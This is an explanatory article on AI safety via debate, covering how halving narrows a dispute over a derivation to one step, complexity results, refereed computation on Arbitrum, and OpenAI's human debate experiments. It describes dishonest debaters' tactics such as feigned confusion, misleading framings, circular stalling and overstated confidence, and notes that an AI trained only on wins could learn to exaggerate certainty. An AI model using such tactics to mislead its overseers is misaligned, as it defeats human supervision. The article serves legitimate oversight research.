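# Narrowing a debate over a derivation to one disputed step

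## How a dispute over a derivation comes down to one step

In AI safety research, debate is a method by which a judge supervises debaters, either people or AI systems, who are more expert than the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. Under its rules, two debaters see a question and each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

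An AI system trained on this game learns whatever wins, so the method is only as good as the link between winning and being right. Irving and colleagues base that link on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must determine whether it holds in a particular setting. They use the board game Go as an analogy. An amateur cannot tell whether a very strong program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for a reply, ask the first for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends, then count the score.

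Much expert knowledge takes the form of a derivation, a chain or tree of steps meant to show that a conclusion follows from accepted starting points. Each step is one inference, small enough to state and challenge separately. Proofs, calculations in physics, and the run of a computer program from input to output are all derivations.

Derivations suit debate because the judge can reject a faulty one without following all of it. If the starting points are true and every step leads from truths to a truth, the conclusion is true. So if both debaters rightly accept the starting points and the conclusion is false, at least one step is false. The judge only needs to see one false step, together with what it starts from, and recognise that it is false. The honest debater may know where that step is, even though the judge does not, and has every reason to point it out.

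A false step shows that the derivation fails, but the conclusion might still be true, as when a pupil gets the right answer by bad algebra. In a debate, the false step decides the verdict because each debater is responsible for their own steps. The drawback is that an honest debater who defends the right answer with a careless step can lose.

### Halving

Suppose two debaters add the numbers from 1 to 8. The honest debater gets 36, and the dishonest debater claims 37. The judge can do one addition but does not want to do eight (counting 0 + 1 as the first). Behind the two answers stand two columns of running totals, which the judge has not seen:

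| After adding | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 | 28 | 29 |
| 8 | 36 | 37 |

The judge asks both debaters for the total after four numbers. Both say 10, so their first disagreement must come later, and the judge drops the first four additions without checking them. After six numbers the honest debater has 21 and the dishonest debater has 22, so the judge drops the last two additions as well. After five numbers both say 15, so only the sixth addition remains. The debaters agree on the total before it and on the number to add, but disagree about the result. The judge calculates that 15 + 6 is 21, and the honest debater wins.

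The procedure always finds a false step because the debaters agree on the value at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the value at the end. Whatever they say about the midpoint, the same is true of one of the two halves. The dishonest debater can choose where to put the false step. Claiming 11 after four numbers, for instance, would move the dispute into the first half instead of the second, but the search would still end at a single incorrect addition.

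The judge never checks the totals 10 and 15, but accepts them because both debaters do. If both debaters had made the same mistake at the third number, the judge would not find out. The procedure protects the judge only when at least one debater is both honest and competent.

Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the derivation's length. A derivation of eight steps takes three questions, one of 1,024 steps takes 10, and one of a million steps takes 20. The judge checks only one step at the end, however long the derivation is.

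In many derivations, the conclusion rests on several sub-claims, each of which rests on others. Beth Barnes, who worked on the first human debate experiments, described this case on the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other works down it, looking for a flaw in one of the leaves, the claims at the bottom that a person can check. The judge sees only one path but learns something about the whole tree, provided that the debater who chose the path was looking for the tree's weakest claim.

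Debaters can narrow a dispute over a long proof in the same way, even though it has no running totals to compare. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that a certain lemma on page 1,729 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree over one inference. In the paper's example, the debaters agree that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree over whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that this conclusion follows from what the debaters agree on.

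A debater who names the first mistake has accepted everything before it, so they cannot switch to attacking another lemma when the challenge goes badly.

### What a judge can decide in principle

Computer scientists can define exactly how much a judge gains from watching experts argue. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and ask which questions it can settle.

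Working alone, H can settle the questions that are easy to answer. If one expert may hand it a piece of evidence, it can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a filled-in sudoku. A second expert who may reply to the first extends its reach again, and so does each further round. Written out, the first debater can win on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

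The first debater can open with a statement x₀ and then answer whatever the opponent says at each turn, so that H finally decides for the first debater.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, H can settle the questions in the class PSPACE, which are all those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, if a description of its state stays small.

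Their worked example, which also uses halving, is counting the primes below a large number such as 2³⁰⁰. The judge can test one number for primality, but not 2³⁰⁰. One debater states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent names that half. The first debater then splits that half the same way, and after 300 rounds only one number is left, which the judge tests.

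The example also depends on the theorem's main assumption, that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Somebody has to know the count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁵⁰ operations to find it, far beyond any computer. They offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this assumption as the chief limit on the original result, because an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps to defend the truth. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work even if the dishonest debater has no such limit.

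Halving a simulation also requires each step to have one right outcome. If the steps involve randomness, a dishonest debater can choose each random outcome so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. For example, if the debater claims that a hundred coin tosses all came up heads, nobody could call any single toss false. Irving and colleagues pointed out this gap themselves and left finding a natural protocol to close it as an open question.

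Debaters can also find the disputed step without rounds of halving. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which one debater writes out every step at once and the other points to a single error. In the sum above, the dishonest debater would write all eight totals, the honest debater would write "sixth", and the judge would look up 15 and 22 and add them. They measure the judge's work as the number of bits the judge must read. For a computation made of *s* elementary logical operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to see which operation the opponent has picked, one for its claimed result, and two for its inputs.

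They also prove that a judge can decide any question that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better. If the judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on what came before, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions that could ever be read, so a question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of its input needs about log₂ *n* readings. They give the example of a million-bit input, which would take around 20 readings. That figure is only the base-2 logarithm of a million, and a long computation on the same input needs somewhat more, such as 43 readings for a trillion operations. This analysis again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

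### Refereed computation

Halving has also been used outside AI safety, in a setting where the debaters need no superhuman powers. A person with a weak computer wants to rent a powerful one but does not trust its owner. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) have the client give the same job to several servers. The client is sure to find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. They built Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. They call the method refereed delegation, and published the journal version as *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

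Nehab and Teixeira (2022) describe the two-party version in detail in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. Both parties run the whole program. Each then sends the referee a hash of the machine's final state, because the state includes everything in memory and registers and may be far too large to send. A hash is a short fingerprint of the state, and in practice nobody can construct a different state with the same hash. If the hashes match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee takes the parties through a binary search over the program's steps, comparing hashes, until it finds a step where the hashes match before but differ after.

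The referee does not need to hold the machine's memory, because one instruction touches only a few words of it. One party supplies those words, along with a short proof that they belong to the state whose fingerprint both sides accepted. The referee carries out the instruction and computes the new fingerprint. If it matches the one that party claimed, that party wins; otherwise it loses. For a run of *t* steps on a machine with *s* words of memory, the referee's effort grows with (log *t* + log *s*) times the size of the fingerprint. A dispute over a trillion steps would take about 40 rounds.

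Such a system now protects real money on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain, where computing is expensive, and reports the results back to it. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025) reported that Arbitrum's current dispute procedure, BoLD, went live on its two main chains in February 2025. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes three stages of narrowing. Parties who disagree about the outcome of a long series of transactions first halve the series repeatedly until they find the block of transactions over which they differ. They then halve the computation inside that block down to a range of 2²³ instructions, a little over eight million, and finally halve that range down to one instruction. They agree on the state before that instruction but not after it, so a program on Ethereum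 executes it to see who is right. A party who stalls and runs out of time loses, and the losing side forfeits the money it put up as a bond. Optimism, a similar network, also narrows disputes to a single processor instruction.

### What narrowing needs

These systems show that halving can work on very long derivations, even when the debaters are strangers and the judge could not repeat the work. Narrowing depends on four conditions, all of which a deterministic program meets by design but an argument in words may not.

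The judge must be able to hold the opponent to a step. A running total can't be changed once it is stated, and a fingerprint commits its sender to every word of memory at once. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits suggests how much commitment matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which two game-playing programs revealed in turn, one arguing for the true digit and the other against it. The honest program won 74.4 per cent of games when its opponent could settle on a false digit during the game, and 88.9 per cent when the opponent had to name the digit first. This rule committed the opponent only to an answer, and holding someone to a step of a verbal argument takes further rules about which claim the next round will address.

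The step must also have only one meaning. "15 + 6" does, and so does a processor instruction whose effect the specification defines. But a sentence in physics may use a word such as "pressure" or "system" that can be read in two ways, and a debater can then assert the sentence in one sense and defend it in the other.

Once the debate has narrowed to one step, the judge has to be able to decide it. The free functor example shows that this may take less knowledge than expected, but Irving and colleagues did not claim to know whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. People also tend to accept an inference because they already believe its conclusion. Some conclusions also rest on many pieces of weak evidence. If the pieces combine in a simple way, such as addition, a debater can state the total and let the opponent challenge any part of it. Irving and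 colleagues thought it unclear whether focusing on one piece gives the right result when the evidence combines in less orderly ways.

Finally, the honest debater must be able to tell which part is wrong. In the sum, the honest debater has the correct totals. In refereed computation, the honest party has run the program and can compare its record with the opponent's at any point. Someone who meets an unfamiliar argument for a false conclusion has no such record. In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments that both debaters know are flawed, although neither knows where the flaw is.

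## Choosing questions, debaters and judges: the first human experiments

It takes experiments to find out whether people can judge such disputes. In 2019 language models could not yet argue well enough to serve as debaters. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell therefore proposed putting people in all three roles. Two experts, one of them lying, would stand in for the AI systems, and a layperson would judge. Irving and Askell expected at least some of the lessons to outlast the AI systems of the day, because people would not change even if the algorithms did.

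A team at OpenAI took this up in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, and it paid contractors to take part in debates. *Writeup* compares the team's problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist by how good the answers look, lazy or wrong answers that look good will earn as much as correct ones. The team wanted rules that would get the layperson correct answers, because similar rules might then work for training an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

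### Physics questions

The team took its physics questions from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, a collection of short, tricky problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube "with a large air bubble in it is floating in water", and the debaters disagree about what happens to the water level after the ice melts.

The level stays the same. If we ignore the surrounding air, floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The melted ice is exactly that weight of water, so it fills the space the ice took up below the surface.

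The bubble can confuse even people who have read the solution. *Icebergs in Baths*, a physics forum post by neorich, describes a version from the book with three icebergs in three brim-full baths, one holding an air bubble, one some unfrozen water and one a railway spike. The printed answer is that the level falls only in the bath with the spike. The poster accepted this for the water and the spike but not for the air, arguing that the trapped air has weight and must push the iceberg slightly deeper, so the water should drop when the ice melts and the air escapes. Other users replied that a bubble at atmospheric pressure makes no difference, because the surrounding air lifts the iceberg by as much as the trapped air weighs it down. A dishonest debater could use the poster's mistaken argument almost word for word.

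Barnes and colleagues wanted a question to have six properties:

- Intelligent, attentive judges often get it wrong, but the debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters understand it fairly well, so they can follow which claims in the debate are true.
- No single, simple argument settles it.
- It needs little formal mathematics.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because somebody has observed the result.
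- Anyone who understands the problem can see that only one answer is right.

A question hard enough to mislead intelligent judges may also mislead the experimenters, so they gave themselves time to read and discuss the solution. Within these limits, they looked for the easiest questions where debate should have worked but didn't, because those would show most clearly what was going wrong. Only a few questions fully satisfied them.

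The experimenters left out formal mathematics because they were "fairly confident that debate will work fine" there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. Their confidence rested on proofs like the one in the original debate paper. Their write-up uses mathematics only for illustration, as in a sample debate about the number of primes up to 20. The experiments therefore excluded the derivations whose steps are easiest to state exactly, and could not show how people would cope with a long proof. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* described a question set that included a few puzzles in probability and statistics but still consisted mostly of harder problems from *Thinking Physics*.

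A question about a slinky, the toy spring, did not meet the requirement of understanding. Videos show beyond doubt what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. A debater whose only reason is "I saw it happen" has no derivation for an opponent to dispute, and the team decided to avoid such questions. Avoiding them is fair in a test of step-by-step argument, but it also excludes much of what experts know. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that debate is at best extremely inefficient at drawing out knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb has always worked".

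Other promising questions turned out to have more than one defensible answer. The team usually discovered this while preparing the dishonest case, when the supposedly wrong answer began to look reasonable. Rewording could help, but even a long explanation may leave some doubt about what the problem means.

To settle such doubts, the team later added a person whom *Debate update* calls the question-definer. Debaters could ask the definer what the problem meant or which simplifications it assumed, and had to accept the reply. The definer saw these questions but not the debate. The definer could read other problems from the same set to learn what its author usually assumed, but could not see the answer to the disputed problem, and was supposed to know no more physics than a judge. The team wanted to keep disputes about wording out of the debates because they came mostly from the experiment's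 setup.

### The debaters

The honest debater argued for the correct answer and had to be truthful throughout. The dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer and could say anything. Both knew more physics than the judge and had thought about the problem for longer. In at least one practice debate, Barnes played both sides.

Irving and Askell had warned that subject experts might be poor liars because they lacked practice or were disinclined to lie. An honest debater's win would then be better evidence of the opponent's weakness than of the judge's skill. An AI system trained to win debates would not have this weakness.

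In her August 2020 post, Barnes advertised for stronger opponents. She wanted people who were good at physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed some dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters. OpenAI was offering $30 an hour for the honest role, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. If the honest side held up, the team planned to bring in more opponents or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

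### The judges

The team first planned to use judges from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, in any form they liked, and many workers would read the transcripts and choose a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The first was their accuracy before they had read anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either the right answer or the wrong one. This is close to what later researchers call consultancy, where one expert advises the judge and nobody argues back. Comparing debate with this baseline would show whether adding a second expert made the judges more accurate.

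The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even when the team screened for able ones, so the team replaced them with intelligent, motivated judges who could ask the debaters questions. These judges spent about an hour on each debate but still did not reliably find the right answer.

After that the team replaced the statistical comparison with a target that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. At that level, honesty would have a clear and systematic advantage that participants should be able to feel. The target was also much quicker to check than a difference between averages, which suited a team that ran most debates internally and changed the rules whenever it found a new way to cheat.

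The change had drawbacks, though. If judges start at 30 per cent correct and finish at 70, debate has helped them a great deal but still fails the test. If they finish at 95 per cent, nobody can say without a baseline whether one expert's explanation would have done as well.

In 2020 the team went back to crowd workers, who now had five minutes to judge only the final round of a debate. Workers recruited through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, also judged badly. The team attributed at least part of this to inattention and weak critical reasoning, and wrote a short screening test. Candidates had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly. They also took a physics quiz, much easier than the debate questions, and had to get at least one answer *wrong*. People who passed could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem without one.

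Irving and Askell had already argued that choosing judges in this way is legitimate, because the aim is to build a method that works and its builders are free to select and train the judges. They also suspected, though only as an intuition, that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, helping people above some level of ability and harming those below it. If they are right, averaging results over careful and careless judges could hide both effects.

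### How free-text debate failed

When debaters argued in free text, the honest debater often could not keep attention on the flaw in the opponent's case. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their arguments in slightly different words.

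In one debate about the icebergs, after the opponent had agreed on a point, the honest debater described an iceberg that had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied, and asked whether the water level would still stay the same after it melted. This was a well-chosen question. Answering "yes" would nearly concede the debate, because an air bubble is only an extreme case of uneven density. Answering "no" would commit the dishonest debater to a false claim about solid ice, which is easier to refute than a claim about bubbles.

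The dishonest debater gave neither answer. They wrote, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. They then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for "A and W" (probably the icebergs containing air and water) when the densities were different. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater feigned confusion to gain time and asked the new question to try to take control of the conversation.

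A judge who doesn't know the physics can't see that, since a sincere person might ask the same questions. The short answer to both is that density doesn't matter as long as the ice floats. But giving that answer uses up the honest debater's next statement, and the opponent still hasn't committed to anything.

Barnes explained to Filan that more careful reading would not solve the problem. When two physicists each report a flaw in the other's argument, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which flaw to look into. The debaters do know, but in free text the honest one cannot force the debate to focus on that flaw.

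Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing how to break the problem down. They would pick a misleading breakdown and then make claims that were each true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. The mistaken argument from the physics forum has this form: the trapped air has weight, extra weight makes an iceberg float deeper, and the air escapes when the ice melts. An opponent who checks these claims one at a time will find nothing to attack, because the error is in counting the air inside the iceberg but not the air outside. A fully written-out derivation would have to include the false step that the displaced water weighs as much as the ice and the trapped air together, but in conversation nobody has to state it.

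The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack the dishonest framework than when it made its own case. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was worried about a similar imbalance between attack and defence that is well known in policy debate, a competitive form practised in American schools and universities. The team also suspected that speaking first or last might be an advantage. They decided that both debaters should move at the same time, each presenting an argument and attacking the other's. They also built a format in which each new round takes up one disputed claim from the round before.

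The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, and the write-up gives neither the number of free-text debates nor the share that judges got right. A few clear failures are enough to show that a format does not make honesty win almost every time, but they don't establish how often free-text debate fails or whether the judges would have done better without a debate.

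### Choices for later experiments

Anyone designing such an experiment must decide what the debaters know that the judge does not. The OpenAI team also tried questions about a passage that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only limited quotations. It preferred physics partly because the judge then has to reason with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which it thought debate would eventually have to handle. But good physics questions are scarce. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes reading comprehension on long texts as a common substitute, because repeatable tests of this kind are hard to devise. A judge who hasn't read a story would probably understand the missing facts once a debater quoted them, so success with stories is weak evidence that a judge could follow a dispute over buoyancy.

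The designer must also decide whether the judge may speak. Before the physics project, people at OpenAI held a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge had little chance to take part, misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. These were single debates on different questions, so they prove little about the value of letting judges speak.

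Live contact also creates a new problem, because people show signs of lying. Irving and Askell described a game in which two debaters argue over whether a photograph that the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. The judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since a liar may struggle to invent them that quickly. An AI system might not, so we would learn nothing about AI debaters from an honest win obtained this way. Judges who read only a finished transcript get fewer of these clues, but they cannot clear up a misunderstanding.

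Finally, the designer has to choose how long the underlying argument should be. Irving and Askell pointed out that a task is a poor test of debate if one debater can write out a complete proof within the limit, because the judge can read the proof and ignore the opponent. If the argument is much longer than the limit, the judge needs the debaters to find the step that matters.

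## Rules for picking the disputed claim in each round

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could escape a good question by talking about something else. The OpenAI team responded with rules that fix what the debaters argue about next, so neither can change the subject. Barnes and colleagues set out the first version in their write-up of the 2019 experiments. Debaters then found new ways to cheat, so the team kept changing the rules. Barnes and Christiano listed these changes in *Debate update* at the end of 2020.

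### One round

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then has four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, which must fit into 250 characters together with the claim or objection they support.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together, as often as they like, within another 250 characters.
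3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. Conceding an objection means adding it to the argument. Challenging it means being ready to stake the whole debate on it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters leave the rest behind.

The team calls the last step recursion. The debate has a depth limit, which falls by one with each round. When the limit reaches zero, or when no challenged objection is left, the judge decides who did better in the last round, and that debater wins the debate.

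The arguments and objections in one round total at most 1,000 characters, about one long paragraph. The full argument can be far larger. If every claim had four supporting claims, a tree with five levels of support would have 1,024 claims at the bottom, but the debaters would follow only one path down it.

Both debaters must support their answers, because a debater who offers no support gives the opponent nothing to attack. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary debate about the sum of a long list of numbers. One AI system says the sum is 92. The other says it is 91, with the first half of the list adding up to 50 and the second half to 41. The first system calls this a lie, refuses to say which half is wrong, and wins because the judge expects the first speaker to be right. Christiano replied that a judge should favour a debater who justifies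 an answer over one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the other's. The team's rules go further and don't let a debater stay silent.

Because both debaters write at the same time, neither can wait to see the other's case and then only attack it. The character limit stops a debater from hiding one false claim among a page of true ones. The limit also makes vague wording hard to avoid, so the team let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". The judge could trust that each number referred to the text it appeared to.

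Debaters must either concede or challenge each objection, so the judge always sees a definite reply. Conceding also helps honest debaters. If they have the right answer but make a careless mistake in a supporting claim, they can accept the correction and carry on instead of having to defend the mistake.

Letting the last round decide the whole debate keeps the judge's task small. If a debater could lose the disputed point and still rely on the rest of the argument, the judge would again have to weigh two long cases against each other. The drawback is that a good case can lose because of one badly defended point. In his exchange with abramdemski, Christiano described a gentler version that the team was using by July 2020. After settling the narrower dispute, the debaters returned to the earlier one and could argue it again, but a debater who had made an untenable claim still received a penalty.

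### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine and the honest debater says eight.

| Round | Range in dispute | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 | 9 | 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | Up to 10 | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
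| 3 | Between 5 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The honest debater is right each time. To support the answer nine, the dishonest debater needs counts for smaller ranges that add up to nine. Suppose they claim that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater doesn't dispute it and instead objects that there are only four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater conceded this, their counts would add up to eight, so they challenge the objection, and it becomes the subject of round 2.

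Now the dishonest debater has to find five primes up to 10. Suppose they claim three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count is correct (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater objects to the second and says there is only one prime between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater challenges this too, which leads to round 3.

The honest debater has already used the cross-examination rule to make the opponent define "between 5 and 10". It means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. No objection is still open, so the judge decides the round. The only whole numbers in the range are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Since 6, 8 and 10 are even and 9 is 3 × 3, 7 is the only prime, and the honest debater wins.

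The judge has looked at only five numbers out of 20, since the debaters agreed on the counts for the rest.

The rules let the honest debater object either to a supporting claim or to the inference drawn from the supporting claims. Suppose the dishonest debater gives two correct counts, four and four, but claims that they add up to nine. Both supporting claims are true, so the honest debater has to object to the addition. In general, if a claim is false, either one of its supporting claims is false or the supporting claims do not establish it. An argument with four supporting claims therefore has five places where an error can be, and the honest debater needs to be able to take the debate to any of them.

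### Who chooses where to go next

A round can end with several challenged objections, but the next round takes up only one. The first rules did not say how to choose it. In the experiments, the dishonest debater chose, which Barnes and colleagues describe as the conservative option. If the honest debater wins even when the opponent chooses, they should also win under more favorable rules.

The honest debater's task is harder when the dishonest debater can choose the disputed claim. The honest debater must be able to win on whichever claim is chosen, so they should raise only objections they can defend and concede any sound objection to their own argument. In the prime example, the dishonest debater could have falsely objected to the honest count of four primes from 11 to 20 and chosen that count as the disputed claim. The honest debater would still have won, because 11, 13, 17 and 19 are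 the only primes in that range. In a physics debate, the dishonest debater could use the same move to choose a true claim that is very hard to explain to the judge.

Letting the dishonest debater choose the claim works only in an experiment, where the organisers know who is dishonest. People training an AI system on questions they cannot answer would not know which debater should choose. Letting the honest debater choose has the same problem, and would also make the method look better than it is. A usable rule has to treat both debaters alike. *Debate update* mentions one such rule, in which both debaters propose a claim and one of the proposals is picked at random.

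A random choice lets a dishonest debater stall, because whenever they get control they can return the debate to the same question. On AXRP, Barnes distinguished the tree of claims that support an answer from the tree of moves open to the debaters. Even if the tree of claims is small, the tree of moves is infinite when debaters can repeat themselves.

Circular arguments can cause the same trouble. In the earlier debate about adding the numbers from 1 to 8, the dishonest debater could say the total after eight numbers is 37 because the total after seven is 29. If asked about the 29, they could say it follows from the 37, since 37 − 8 = 29. The arithmetic is right both times, but the debate never reaches the sixth addition, where the error is. A depth limit would end this debate, but the judge would then have to rule on a total they cannot check.

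The team's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to recurse. At the end of each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses which claim to dispute next. If both are, one is picked at random to choose.

Suppose that a win earns 100 points and each recursion deducts 2 from the debater who asks for it. An honest debater who needs ten rounds to reach a step that the judge can check loses at most 20 points to win 100. A debater who repeats the same circular argument 20 times loses 40 and is no closer to winning. The honest debater doesn't have to follow a circular argument. They can give a different answer and leave the opponent to take the deduction for the next round. If the opponent declines, the judge is left with an unsupported answer and has no reason to believe it.

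The payment in each round has to be small enough that an honest debater can afford to continue to the disputed step. Even small payments add up over a very long derivation, and a debater who is right may pay more to prove it than they gain by winning.

### True claims that mislead

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps only if the argument contains a false claim. The mistaken iceberg argument in the physics forum contained no false claims. An honest debater who had to attack one of its claims would lose the next round because the opponent would be defending something true.

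An opponent's claims can all be true without supporting the opponent's answer. The first rules dealt with this by allowing objections to the structure of an argument. Under the later rules, each argument included questions about particular claims and one about which of the two main answers the claims favour when taken together. If the opponent's claims are true but don't support the opponent's answer, the honest debater can make this last question the subject of the next round. In the iceberg debate, they could accept everything about the trapped air and then point out that the argument leaves out the air around the iceberg.

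Judges may find this question harder than one about a single claim, because they have to look at all the claims together. But it can be divided like any other question. The debaters give supporting claims for their answers, and in the next round they might debate only whether the surrounding air lifts the iceberg.

On AXRP, Barnes suggested a related safeguard: letting debaters argue about whether a statement relied on a dubious method of persuasion. Monitors who were not judging the debate could also watch for anything suspicious, and the rules could ban rhetoric that tends to mislead people, such as changing the subject to politics. She thought such measures could fix many of the problems people first think of when they hear about debate, but she was not confident they would be enough.

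### Better answers instead of true ones

The word "true" also caused difficulties. *Debate update* gives the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or has no truth value. A judge who must call it true or false has to settle that question in the philosophy of language before getting to the dispute.

Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters argue about which of two answers was better. Each debater posed and answered several sub-questions, and the opponent could propose a different answer to any of them. The change was smaller than it sounds, because judges under the first rules already had to decide whether a claim was "more accurate and helpful" with an objection attached than without it.

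Comparing answers also protects honest debaters from irrelevant corrections. A floating iceberg displaces slightly less than its own weight of water, because the surrounding air holds it up a little. If the judge checked only whether a claim was strictly true, a dishonest debater could use this to refute the usual statement that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and win despite giving a much worse account of what happens. If the judge compares answers, the dishonest debater has to offer a better one, and an answer that correctly accounts for the air will not support the wrong conclusion.

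Many practical questions do not have a true answer. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of where to go on holiday. One AI system suggests a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport would not be ready in time. The first replies that paying for a faster passport would still cost less than the flight to the destination the other system prefers. Each of these statements can be checked, but the question is which trip is better.

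### Answers with probabilities

An honest expert is often unsure and needs to be able to say so. But if the judge only picks a winner, admitting uncertainty is a losing strategy. *Debate update* gives the example of a claim that has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. The claim is true in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases the dishonest debater wins because the more confident answer looks better. An AI system trained on these wins would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

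The remedy is to score the debaters on how accurate their probabilities prove to be, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people get the highest score on average by stating the probability they really believe. One example is to give each debater the logarithm of the probability that they assigned to what turned out to be the case. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains a small lead:

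log₂(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.03 points.

If it is false, the honest debater had left it a 2 per cent chance of being false and the dishonest debater only 0.01 per cent, so the honest debater gains a much larger lead:

log₂(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 7.64 points.

Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2.8 points from the 98 true ones, and the honest debater gains about 15.3 from the two false ones. The honest debater finishes 12.4 points ahead despite losing 98 times.

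In general, if *p* is the real probability and *q* is the one the opponent states, the honest debater's average lead is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so no misstatement does better on average than the truth. Barnes and Christiano planned to score debaters by this measure and train them to maximize their expected score rather than their number of wins.

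Unlike a weather forecast, which can be scored against the next day's weather, a debate has to be scored using the judge's verdict. If judges wrongly accept one of the two false claims, the honest debater loses half of their gains. The scoring rule removes the reward for exaggeration, but judges must still recognise the rare failures.

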